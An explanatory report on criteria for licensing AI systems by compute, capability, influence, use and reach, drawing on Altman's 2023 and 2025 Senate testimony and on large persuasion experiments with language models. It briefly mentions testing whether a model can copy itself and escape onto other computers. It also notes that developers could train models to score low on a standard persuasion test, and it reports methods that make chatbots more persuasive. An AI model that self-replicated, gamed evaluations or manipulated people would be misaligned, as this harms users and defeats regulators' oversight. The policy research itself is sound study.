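# Which AI systems should need a government license: criteria based on capability and influence, and the responses to them

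## What a license is and what a licensing criterion must settle

AI licensing requires developers to get government permission before they train or release certain artificial intelligence systems. Governments already regulate medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors this way. The idea of licensing AI became widely known in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended it to a US Senate subcommittee. Companies, researchers and legislators have since proposed many versions. AI includes both spam filters and programs that can help design a pathogen, so each version needs a licensing criterion, a test for which systems need permission.

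### Licenses and the alternatives to them

A license is government permission that a developer must get before developing or releasing a system, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing the most capable AI models, describes a demanding version called "approval regulation". Under this scheme, a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that show it is safe.

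Registration is a lighter duty, in which the developer notifies an authority of a system and then goes ahead. But if the authority can refuse the notice, registration is in effect a license. How much control this gives depends on how long the authority has to refuse and what evidence it can demand. In the US, for example, a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937; its maker had not checked its toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after another drug disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required trials for effectiveness.

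Mandatory testing requires a developer to test a system, and perhaps to report the results, but no one has to approve them. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, which deters carelessness but suits harms that money can repair. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules cannot adequately control.

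A power to block lets an authority stop a particular release or use that would otherwise need no permission. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar a person from serving as a director of a publicly traded company, although nobody needs a license to become one. If the authority does nothing, the system goes on sale, whereas a license requirement would keep it off the market.

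### What regulators approve in three other industries

Drug companies need the FDA's consent both to test a drug in people and to sell it. Before any human trial, the company must show the FDA its animal test results and its plan for testing in people, and the agency decides whether going ahead is reasonably safe. The trials start with 20 to 80 volunteers and grow in stages to as many as about 3,000 patients. The company then applies to market the drug, and the agency aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months. Companies often keep studying the drug after approval.

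Aircraft makers also need more than one approval, but each covers something different. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first decides which rules a design must meet, including special conditions for unusual features. As the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) explains, the manufacturer and the agency then agree on how the company will show that it complies with each rule, and ground and flight tests follow. A type certificate approves the design, and a separate production certificate authorizes mass production. Each aircraft built under the production certificate can get its airworthiness certificate "without further showing".

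Modified designs complicate licensing. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, the agency saw only minor changes between the Boeing 737 MAX and the previous generation of 737, so it amended the earlier certificate. Amending a certificate typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for certifying a new type. Authorities around the world grounded the MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. AI developers revise their products far more often than Boeing revises an airframe, so an AI licensing law has to define which changes need new approval.

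Nuclear power has the clearest split between building and operating. Under the older US procedure, a construction permit allows a company to build a plant but not to run it, and the company must apply again, with the final design, for an operating license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* also describes a combined license, available since 1989, under which the plant may start only once the NRC has verified that the required inspections and tests succeeded. In March 2026 the NRC added another pathway, meant to make licensing advanced reactors faster and cheaper (NRC, 2026).

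*Certified Safe* applies this staged approach to AI, with the FAA as its main model. A developer would need authorization before training a model. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on the requirements for release and the experiments to test whether the model meets them. The developer could release the model only after it passed.

### How a general-purpose model is made

Unlike an aircraft, which has one purpose that the regulator knows, a general-purpose AI model (also called a foundation model) has no fixed purpose. The developer first trains it on a vast body of text and other data, usually by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text. This produces a set of numbers, called weights, with which the model can answer questions, translate, write software and do much else that nobody specified individually. The developer then trains the model further on narrower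 data, partly to make it refuse harmful requests.

The developer may then offer a chatbot built on the model, sell access so that other companies' software can send the model requests, or publish the weights for anyone to download. One model can end up inside a tutoring service, a legal research tool and a hospital's record system. The firms behind those products may train it further or connect it to search engines and other software. Users also find better ways to prompt it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that simply telling a model to reason step by step can markedly improve its performance. A regulator who approves the model on the day of release has therefore seen only some of what people will later do with it.

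Drug approval is a partial parallel. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but its *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that doctors may generally prescribe it for others when they judge this medically appropriate. Off-label prescribing departs from a list of uses that the agency has studied, whereas a general-purpose model may have no meaningful list of uses.

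A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Anderljung and colleagues limit the term to models that could have capabilities posing severe risks to public safety. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by advances in capability alone. They worried that if the law applied only to dangerous models, somebody would have to judge a model's danger before anyone knew whether the law applied to it.

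### The choices in every proposal

A license can cover a model, a developer or a use. Licensing a model resembles certifying an aircraft design. Licensing a developer is closer to licensing a bank, where the authority judges whether the institution is fit to operate and can later revoke its authorization. Licensing a use requires whoever supplies or runs a system for a purpose such as medical diagnosis to hold a license, and doesn't restrict the underlying model's other uses.

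Governments must separately decide whether to require a license before training, before release, or both. Waiting until release is simpler and closer to what most industries do. But Anderljung and colleagues see reasons to start earlier, since thieves can steal a finished model before its release, companies use new models internally, and some models may never be sold to the public. Starting earlier burdens research and new entrants, though Anderljung and colleagues suggest government subsidies could ease that burden.

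Someone also has to set the licensing threshold and update it. A legislature that writes a number into a statute gives developers certainty, but the number can become outdated. A regulator can revise a list of dangerous capabilities as knowledge improves, but may also keep expanding it. Anderljung and colleagues call this "regulatory creep" and suggest that legislatures could restrain it by stating the factors the regulator must consider.

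Exemptions matter as much as the line between licensed and unlicensed systems. Drafters may want to spare small firms, academic research or models with published weights, but each exemption leaves a gap if a dangerous system fits it. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models out of their definition, even dangerous ones, because they think more targeted laws suit them better. That excludes systems like the narrow drug-discovery system in an experiment they cite, which produced more than 40,000 candidates when researchers asked it for the most toxic molecules it could find.

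### Five measures

Proposals draw their criteria from five kinds of measure. The rules in the table are invented, to show each kind at its plainest.

| Criterion | A rule of this kind | When a developer can tell whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations needs a license | Before training |
| Capability | A model needs a license if tests show that it helps a non-expert make a biological weapon | During or after training |
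| Influence | A chatbot needs a license if talking to it shifts people's stated views by five percentage points or more | After trials with people |
| Use | Any system that ranks job applicants needs a license, whatever model lies beneath it | When someone plans that product |
| Reach | A chatbot needs a license to go beyond 50 million monthly users | After release |

The last column limits the choice of stage. A general-purpose model has no test results or users before training, so a license at that point must be based on compute or a forecast of the model's capabilities. A reach criterion cannot apply to a first release, but it can apply later as the system's reach grows.

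The measures also differ in how closely they track danger. Safety laws are ultimately meant to limit risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Some industries regulate risk directly. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that risk would be the ideal basis for AI decisions too, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this. They consider capability the better of the available substitutes. They call compute "a very imperfect proxy", though one that developers can measure easily and forecast early. They would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, and let capability tests trigger the serious safety measures.

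The same reasoning applies to the other three criteria. A use criterion tracks harm closely when the harm is specific to a setting, as when a hiring system wrongly rejects applicants, but it doesn't cover whatever else the model can do. Reach measures how many people a fault would affect, not whether there is one. Influence is harder to place. A change in belief is a real effect on people, unlike a count of arithmetic operations, but whether persuasion is harmful depends on who uses it and for what purpose. A chatbot that talks people into getting vaccinated may score as high as one that talks them into a fraud.

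Some developers already apply capability criteria to themselves through company safety frameworks. These published policies name the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards before the developer trains a model further or releases it. By mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues counted three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous action, among other things. At a summit in South Korea that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Under a voluntary framework, the company sets the thresholds, judges the results and can rewrite the policy, whereas a license would give the final decision to a public authority.

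### Two ways to be wrong

Any licensing criterion can be over-inclusive, covering systems that need no regulation, or under-inclusive, leaving out systems that need it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, shows that the term "artificial intelligence" is both. A definition based on achieving goals covers game-playing programs, but it can exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. His other requirements include that a definition be precise, easy to apply, and usable as technology changes. These requirements can conflict with accuracy. A compute threshold, for example, is precise and easy to check, but it can cover a model that needs no regulation or miss one that does.

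To count a licensing criterion's errors, suppose a country has ten AI systems and we know for certain which four are dangerous. One draft law requires a license for any system trained with at least 100 units of compute. A rival draft requires one for any system whose persuasion effect, the average change in stated belief compared with a control group, is at least five percentage points.

| System | Dangerous? | Compute | Persuasion effect | Compute rule | Influence rule |
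|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives usable help with pathogens | Yes | 300 | 6 | Correct | Correct |
| School tutoring chatbot | No | 200 | 3 | False alarm | Correct |
| Model that breaks into power-grid software | Yes | 150 | 1 | Correct | Miss |
| Weather forecaster | No | 120 | 0 | False alarm | Correct |
| Video generator for film studios | No | 110 | 2 | False alarm | Correct |
| Translation tool | No | 10 | 1 | Correct | Correct |
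| Fake personas that mislead voters | Yes | 5 | 9 | Miss | Correct |
| Quit-smoking coach | No | 5 | 8 | Correct | False alarm |
| Designer of toxic molecules | Yes | 1 | 0 | Miss | Miss |
| Spam filter | No | 1 | 0 | Correct | Correct |

The compute rule makes five errors (three false alarms and two misses), and the influence rule makes three (one false alarm and two misses). The influence rule does better here, but not necessarily in general. If the country had two more harmless coaching apps, the influence rule would wrongly flag both, and each rule would make five errors.

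Adjusting the rules mostly reduces either misses or false alarms while increasing the other. Lowering the compute line to 5 covers the fake personas, but also the translation tool and the quit-smoking coach. Requiring a license when a system meets either test cuts the misses to one but raises the false alarms to four. Requiring one only when a system meets both tests removes every false alarm but misses three of the four dangerous systems. No version catches the system that designs toxic molecules, because it is small and doesn't persuade anyone.

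The influence rule also correctly requires a license for the pathogen chatbot, but only because the chatbot is persuasive. A license review built around persuasion might never test the chatbot's biological capabilities.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. A false alarm here means paperwork and delay for a weather forecaster, while a miss could mean a blackout or a poisoning, so a legislature might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. How many to accept is a political judgment, and a real regulator must make it without the table's second column, because nobody knows for certain which systems are dangerous.

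## Sam Altman's proposal to the US Senate in May 2023

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, less than six months earlier, and its most advanced model, GPT-4, in March. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by software trained on his speeches to clone his voice. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists two other witnesses: Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. Several senators said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Senator Richard Durbin said he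 couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

### A license above "a threshold of capabilities"

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing AI models "above a threshold of capabilities", but he didn't say which capabilities. His proposal was weaker in the prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), where he asked for "licensing or registration requirements", which would allow registration without licensing. He discussed disinformation separately, and the remedies he suggested for it were company usage policies, research and standards for tracing where content comes from.

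Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and he wanted a yes or no from Altman on whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, but Graham cut him off before he could say which tools he meant. Altman also agreed that a new agency should issue the licenses and be able to revoke them.

Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed three, which together amount to licensing in the strict sense. The first was an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the license. The second was a set of safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. The third was independent audits.

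He was less consistent about timing. When Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about a six-month pause in AI development, Altman said he preferred safety standards that a model must pass "before training". At that stage, a regulator could rely only on a forecast or tests of earlier models.

Senator Mazie Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, and pointed out that the government could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He wasn't sure how long it would take to get there.

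### The exchange with Senator Ossoff

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what a licensing law would cover. Altman first said he would exempt smaller companies, small-scale researchers and open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, though lighter rules might apply to them. He would set a threshold above these and require a license for systems that crossed it.

Altman said the easiest way to draw the line for licensing was by the amount of compute that goes into a model, though he wasn't sure this was the best way. He said the threshold would have to change, and might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. If a better algorithm produces the same ability with a tenth of the compute, a fixed threshold no longer covers models with that ability.

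Altman preferred capability thresholds, which he called harder to set but more accurate. A model would need a license if it could do certain things specified by Congress. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman wanted to send a considered answer later, but Ossoff told him to go ahead because he wasn't making law.

Altman told Senator Ossoff that, "in the spirit of just opining," a good threshold for licensing would be "a model that can persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs". He said a model that could help create novel biological agents would also be "a great threshold", and added, "Things like that".

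Altman improvised the sentence about influence as an example, just after he had tried to postpone his answer. He hadn't mentioned influence when he gave Kennedy his three rules. Quoted alone, the sentence looks like OpenAI policy.

Earlier in the hearing, Hawley had described research in which a language model predicted how groups of people would answer opinion surveys. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. Altman called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade, including in one-on-one conversation, one of his "areas of greatest concern". In his answer to Hawley, he proposed disclosure rules, voluntary company policies and public education, but didn't mention licensing.

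### What "can influence" would cover

Read literally, Altman's words cover every chatbot. A tutoring program that corrects a pupil's arithmetic changes a belief, and a navigation app that suggests another road changes behavior. Because he spoke of a model that *can* influence people, any model that writes fluent prose would qualify, since it can write a campaign letter, even if nobody uses it for that. Making a model more accurate would make it fit the definition better, because people have more reason to believe accurate answers.

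Altman can't have meant that every model able to influence people should need a license. He had told Senator Hirono that licensing wasn't for existing models, yet a few minutes after suggesting the criterion, he told Senator Ossoff that these systems "do have the capability to influence in obvious and in very nuanced ways". Marcus had already cited a study, not yet peer-reviewed, which found that opinionated language models change their users' views. If existing models influence people and don't need licenses, the threshold must be something more than influence. Read literally, the criterion would also cover every open-source model that can hold a conversation, and Altman wanted to exempt those.

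Altman's three verbs, "persuade," "manipulate" and "influence," leave the extra element unclear. Persuading someone can mean giving them good reasons, while manipulating them usually means getting around their judgment. "Influence" covers both, plus anything else that affects what people think or do. A court might interpret it in light of the other two verbs, but anyone drafting a statute would have to choose a narrower meaning.

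One option is to require a license only if a model influences people by more than a set amount, or by more than a skilled human persuader could. The law would have to specify the topic, the audience and how long the effect must last, and persuasion experiments would have to be precise enough to show whether a model exceeds the threshold.

A law could instead cover only systems that somebody builds or uses to change minds. The developer of a general-purpose model often has no such aim. Such a law would also not cover a case that worried Marcus, who told Hawley that a system might manipulate people without anyone intending it, because its training data had given it a slant.

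Deception comes closer to what most people find wrong with manipulation. The law would cover influence through false claims or a hidden source, such as a chatbot posing as a person. But nearly any language model can write a lie on request, so deception is better as a description of how a model is used than as a way to define a class of models. Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only the act, and Altman said both. A rule against deceiving people seems much easier to write than a rule against models that can deceive.

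Scale is a fourth possibility. A chatbot with 100 million users would change 200,000 votes if it swayed one user in 500. A far more persuasive chatbot that swayed one user in ten would change only 1,000 votes if it had 10,000 users.

The table applies each reading to four invented systems and shows which would need a license.

| System | Literal | Degree | Intent | Deception | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
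| General chatbot with an accidental slant; slight effect on each of 100 million users | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Honest quit-smoking coach; strong effect on 20,000 users | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fake personas that mislead voters; strong effect on 5,000 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| System that selects honest advertisements; slight effect on each of 200 million people | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

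Neither degree nor intent distinguishes the fake personas from the quit-smoking coach. Deception does, but a test based on it would miss the slanted chatbot, which could change far more votes. Of the four criteria, only degree describes something a model can do, as Altman's wording requires, and would let a regulator test the model before release. Intent, deception and scale depend mostly on what people do with a model, so a law based on them would replace the capability threshold with a criterion based on use or reach.

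Altman's biological example has less of this problem. The ability to help create a new pathogen is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and most software clearly lacks it. The law would still need to define how much help counts, because a biology textbook also provides some.

### The written answers of June 2023

After the hearing, Altman (2023) answered senators' follow-up questions on June 22 in *Questions for the Record*. He wrote that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the "most highly capable foundation models", meaning those likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe. License holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. Altman said it was still an open question how to define these models precisely and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

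This threshold compares each new model with its predecessors. Unlike the two he had offered Ossoff, it uses no compute figure or list of dangerous abilities. It would rise whenever a developer showed that a more capable model was safe. A law based on it would need some overall measure of capability, because one model may be better at biology and another at writing software.

Kennedy had asked which dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI ran, and which tests a model had to pass before release. Altman answered the first question by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks and safeguards. He answered the second by describing a process, because OpenAI had no fixed list of passing scores that a regulator could adopt. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as a refusal rate for a category of risky output, and sometimes judged whether its understanding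 of the risks had stabilized. A safety board gave extra review to models that seemed likely to have much greater or newer abilities, often because OpenAI had trained them with far more compute. So in 2023 OpenAI relied partly on compute, the measure that Altman had called easiest but perhaps not best.

Altman's written answers do not mention influence on beliefs or behavior again as a licensing criterion. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had dropped the idea, because nobody asked about it. The Senate Judiciary Committee printed written questions to Altman from Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis, but none from Ossoff. Still, Durbin had asked which specific regulations OpenAI supported, and OpenAI could have included an influence criterion in that answer if it wanted one in law.

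### IBM's and Marcus's alternatives

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses that pose the greatest risks to people. IBM called this "precision regulation". Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk uses, including by testing for bias, and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then a bill, which took a similar approach and would ban some uses.

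She was less firm on licenses. When Graham asked whether AI tools should need one, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". She told him the country didn't need a new agency, because existing regulators could act within their own fields. But she conceded to Senator Chris Coons that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she later told Senator Cory Booker she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

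Hirono doubted that rules based on use could handle a general-purpose system. She said people can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with something like election fraud, and she didn't see how IBM's approach, "precision regulation," would distinguish between them. Her objection is strong for anonymous users, since a fraudster won't apply for a license, but weaker for businesses that openly use AI for a known purpose. Montgomery noted that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether a person or a tool made the decision. A regulator can find that company and inspect its system. Precision regulation would therefore work better for banks and employers, and would do little to stop anonymous propagandists.

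Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a product reaches about 100 million people. To get a license, the developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus thought companies could still release a system to a million or 10 million people, which might reveal problems before it reached everyone.

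The growing audience resembles the growing groups of volunteers in a drug trial, except that the FDA reviews a drug before the first volunteer takes it. Marcus didn't derive his figure from data and at one point introduced it with "let's say". But a criterion based on reach suits the harms he emphasized, such as misinformation and subtle shifts in opinion, because they grow with the audience. It also spares most small developers without a special exemption.

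Other harms can come from a single user, such as someone who gets help making a pathogen. One of Marcus's own examples also fits poorly with a threshold of 100 million. A few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, someone outside the company built Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave models access to the internet and to source code. Marcus said an outside agency should check a product like this for cybersecurity risks before release, and he set no condition about the size of its audience.

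### Concentration, regulatory capture and open source

Booker feared that a few companies would dominate AI as they had the internet. He noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic, another AI developer. Altman expected only a few companies to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required. He saw dangers in this but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to watch.

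Marcus feared a mixture of technocracy and oligarchy, in which a few companies shape people's beliefs with systems trained on data that outsiders can't examine. An influence criterion based only on persuasion tests of single models wouldn't detect this power, because it comes from the number of people who rely on the same few systems.

Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, and Marcus named regulatory capture. The term usually means that an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Marcus described a related problem, in which the government appears to act but mainly creates burdens that only big companies can carry, which keeps small ones out. Hawley raised capture in the usual sense, saying that US agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate. He suggested letting people who suffer harm sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits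 can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Blumenthal was more worried that the companies would easily outmaneuver any new agency that lacked money and scientists.

Altman himself had raised the concern that regulation could burden small firms. He told Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that it would be a mistake to impose rules that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Marcus said he fully agreed.

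An exemption like this protects startups that stay well below the frontier, but not a company that is catching up with the leaders, which would need a license just as it began to compete with them. It also doesn't answer Hawley's objection, because an agency that licensed only a handful of companies would depend on them for much of its knowledge. There was a small sign of this at the hearing, when Kennedy asked for details of the safety tests and wondered who was qualified to administer the rules, and Altman offered to send the tests and recommend people. Licensing may still be a good idea, but OpenAI's interest in it is a good reason for someone other than OpenAI to write the criterion.

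Open-source developers had reason to worry despite Altman's assurances. He told Welch that they would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm. A compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve could eventually reach the models they train. Meeting the conditions of a license could be harder than staying below the threshold. OpenAI offers its most capable models only through its own services. Altman explained in his prepared testimony that this allows the company to monitor misuse and act on it. A developer who has published a model's weights can't do that or recall the copies. If an agency made OpenAI's safeguards the standard, it would in effect forbid publishing the weights of any model above the threshold, even if the law didn't mention open source.

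### Altman's position in May 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He said ChatGPT had more than 500 million users a week. That is five times the audience at which Marcus had wanted a safety review. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

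Cruz's question was leading, since few witnesses would defend anything "heavy-handed". He also asked about AI in general, whereas Altman had proposed licenses only for the most capable future models. Much of Altman's explanation concerned access to training data, building infrastructure and chips in the United States, and technical standards that come too early. But the licensing agency he had recommended in 2023, with tests that models must pass before release, is a prior approval process, and he made no exception for it in his answer to Cruz.

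Lima-Strong saw a "notable shift in posture" among some industry leaders, including Altman. He overstated the shift when he wrote that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release, because Cruz had asked about government approval. Later in the hearing, Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's own process.

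When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". But he added that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that he wanted one light-touch federal framework, because complying with 50 sets of state rules would slow OpenAI down. He complained to Senator Eric Schmitt that European users got some new features late because of the long process a model must go through there before release.

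When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency at the 2023 hearing, Altman first said that it might slow American companies and let China or another country get ahead. He treated this then as a risk to keep in mind when designing the agency, but by 2025 he was using it to argue against government approval.

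## Can influence on beliefs be measured well enough to license by it

In 2023, Altman suggested licensing models that can change people's beliefs. Such a license would need a test that a regulator could run before release. Researchers have since run large randomized experiments on how well language models persuade, and they can measure the average effect of a conversation to within a point or two on a 100-point scale. But the result also depends on the prompt, the audience and the length of the messages, so a licensing criterion would have to specify all three.

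### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with a tax on flights from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns half of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for the tax, and the other half, the control group, to talk to a chatbot about gardening. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Everyone then rates the tax again. If both groups averaged 45 at the start and now average 56 and 46, the persuasion effect is 10 points. Comparing the first group only with its own earlier answers would give 11, but one of those points is drift that also appears in the control group.

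An effect of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a few people moved by much more, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. The experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each model was instructed to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies. Participants could stop after two exchanges, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, so a test that used only single messages would understate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

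### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, ten times the training compute added about 1.6 points. Among models post-trained by their developers, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

At the frontier, post-training, the training that follows a model's initial run, made more difference than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size, but in a direct comparison the later one moved opinion 3.5 points more. Under the fitted trend, a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.2 points.

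The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with published weights, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method helped much less with models that companies had already post-trained heavily.

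Of the eight strategies, telling the model to supply many facts and much evidence worked best. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the plain prompt.

Personalization added about 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point, even when the model knew a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. These experiments suggest that a license aimed at the tailored messages that worried Senator Hawley in 2023 would miss most of what makes a chatbot persuasive.

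### AI against expert persuaders

A legislature could avoid setting a numerical threshold by requiring a license for any model that persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this comparison in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models included ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

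| Persuader | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Frontier AI models | About 13 to 14 |

The coaching lasted eight hours and showed debaters what the AI would have written in their place. It didn't produce a statistically clear improvement.

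The debaters had written replies of about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to about the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So under a human benchmark, the same models would need a license at full length and speed but might not need one under those limits.

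Altman spoke of behavior as well as beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were unrelated, so a law covering both would need a separate test for each.

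### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 study has the longest follow-up so far. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of its participants again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after the conversation. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

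This weakens the case for treating one persuasive conversation as a lasting danger. Elections remain a concern, because an effect that lasts a few weeks can still decide a vote. Many people also talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has shown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. But people outside a study may not sit through 14 minutes of political argument, the median length in the 2026 experiments on attitudes. The experiments measure the effect on people who take part, and provide little evidence of how many people would have such conversations outside a study.

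### Drawing a line at ten points

Suppose a law requires a license for any model with a persuasion effect of 10 points or more. The table applies this threshold, and a stricter one of 8 points, to results from the 2025 experiments.

| Model and set-up | Effect (points) | License at 10? | License at 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | Yes | Yes |
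| Grok-3 | 9.1 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reward model | About 9 | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B without reward model | About 6 | No | No |
| Average across models, prompt asking for facts | 10.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Average across models, plain prompt | 8.3 | No | Yes |

If the line is set at 10, GPT-4o starts to need a license because of an update that didn't change its name, and the typical model crosses the line when someone tells it to use more facts. If the line is set at 8, the small Llama model crosses it when someone adds a program that chooses among its replies, even though the model's weights stay the same.

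The 10-point line also covers different models from a compute threshold. Rough published estimates put the training compute of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 above 10²⁶ operations and that of GPT-4o below it. A compute threshold at that level would cover Grok-3, which falls below the 10-point line, and miss the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive of the four.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. In the 2026 study, groups of about 1,000 conversations gave margins of about 1.5 points either way, too wide for a regulator to tell whether GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 was really above 10 points. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many conversations. At the £12 an hour that participants earned, 4,000 sessions of 20 minutes would cost about £16,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

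The choice of participants can change the measured effect more than the choice of model. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants, but 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the model's position. The average set-up would therefore be below a 10-point threshold if tested on the general public, but well above it if tested only on people who initially disagreed.

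A regulator could make scores comparable by fixing the audience, issues, prompt and timing in a standard protocol. But developers could then train their models to score low on it. A model that refuses to discuss the protocol's issues would score near zero and might still argue fluently about other issues.

### Licensing a model or a product

A regulator has to decide how much to optimize a model for persuasion when testing it, and the cautious choice is to measure the model at its most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what such a test might find by selecting the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt and training. The average effect was 15.9 points. But when tested this way, even small models can come close to frontier models, as Llama-3.1-8B did, and every new technique could push exempt models over the licensing threshold. A license requirement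 would also come too late for models whose weights are already public.

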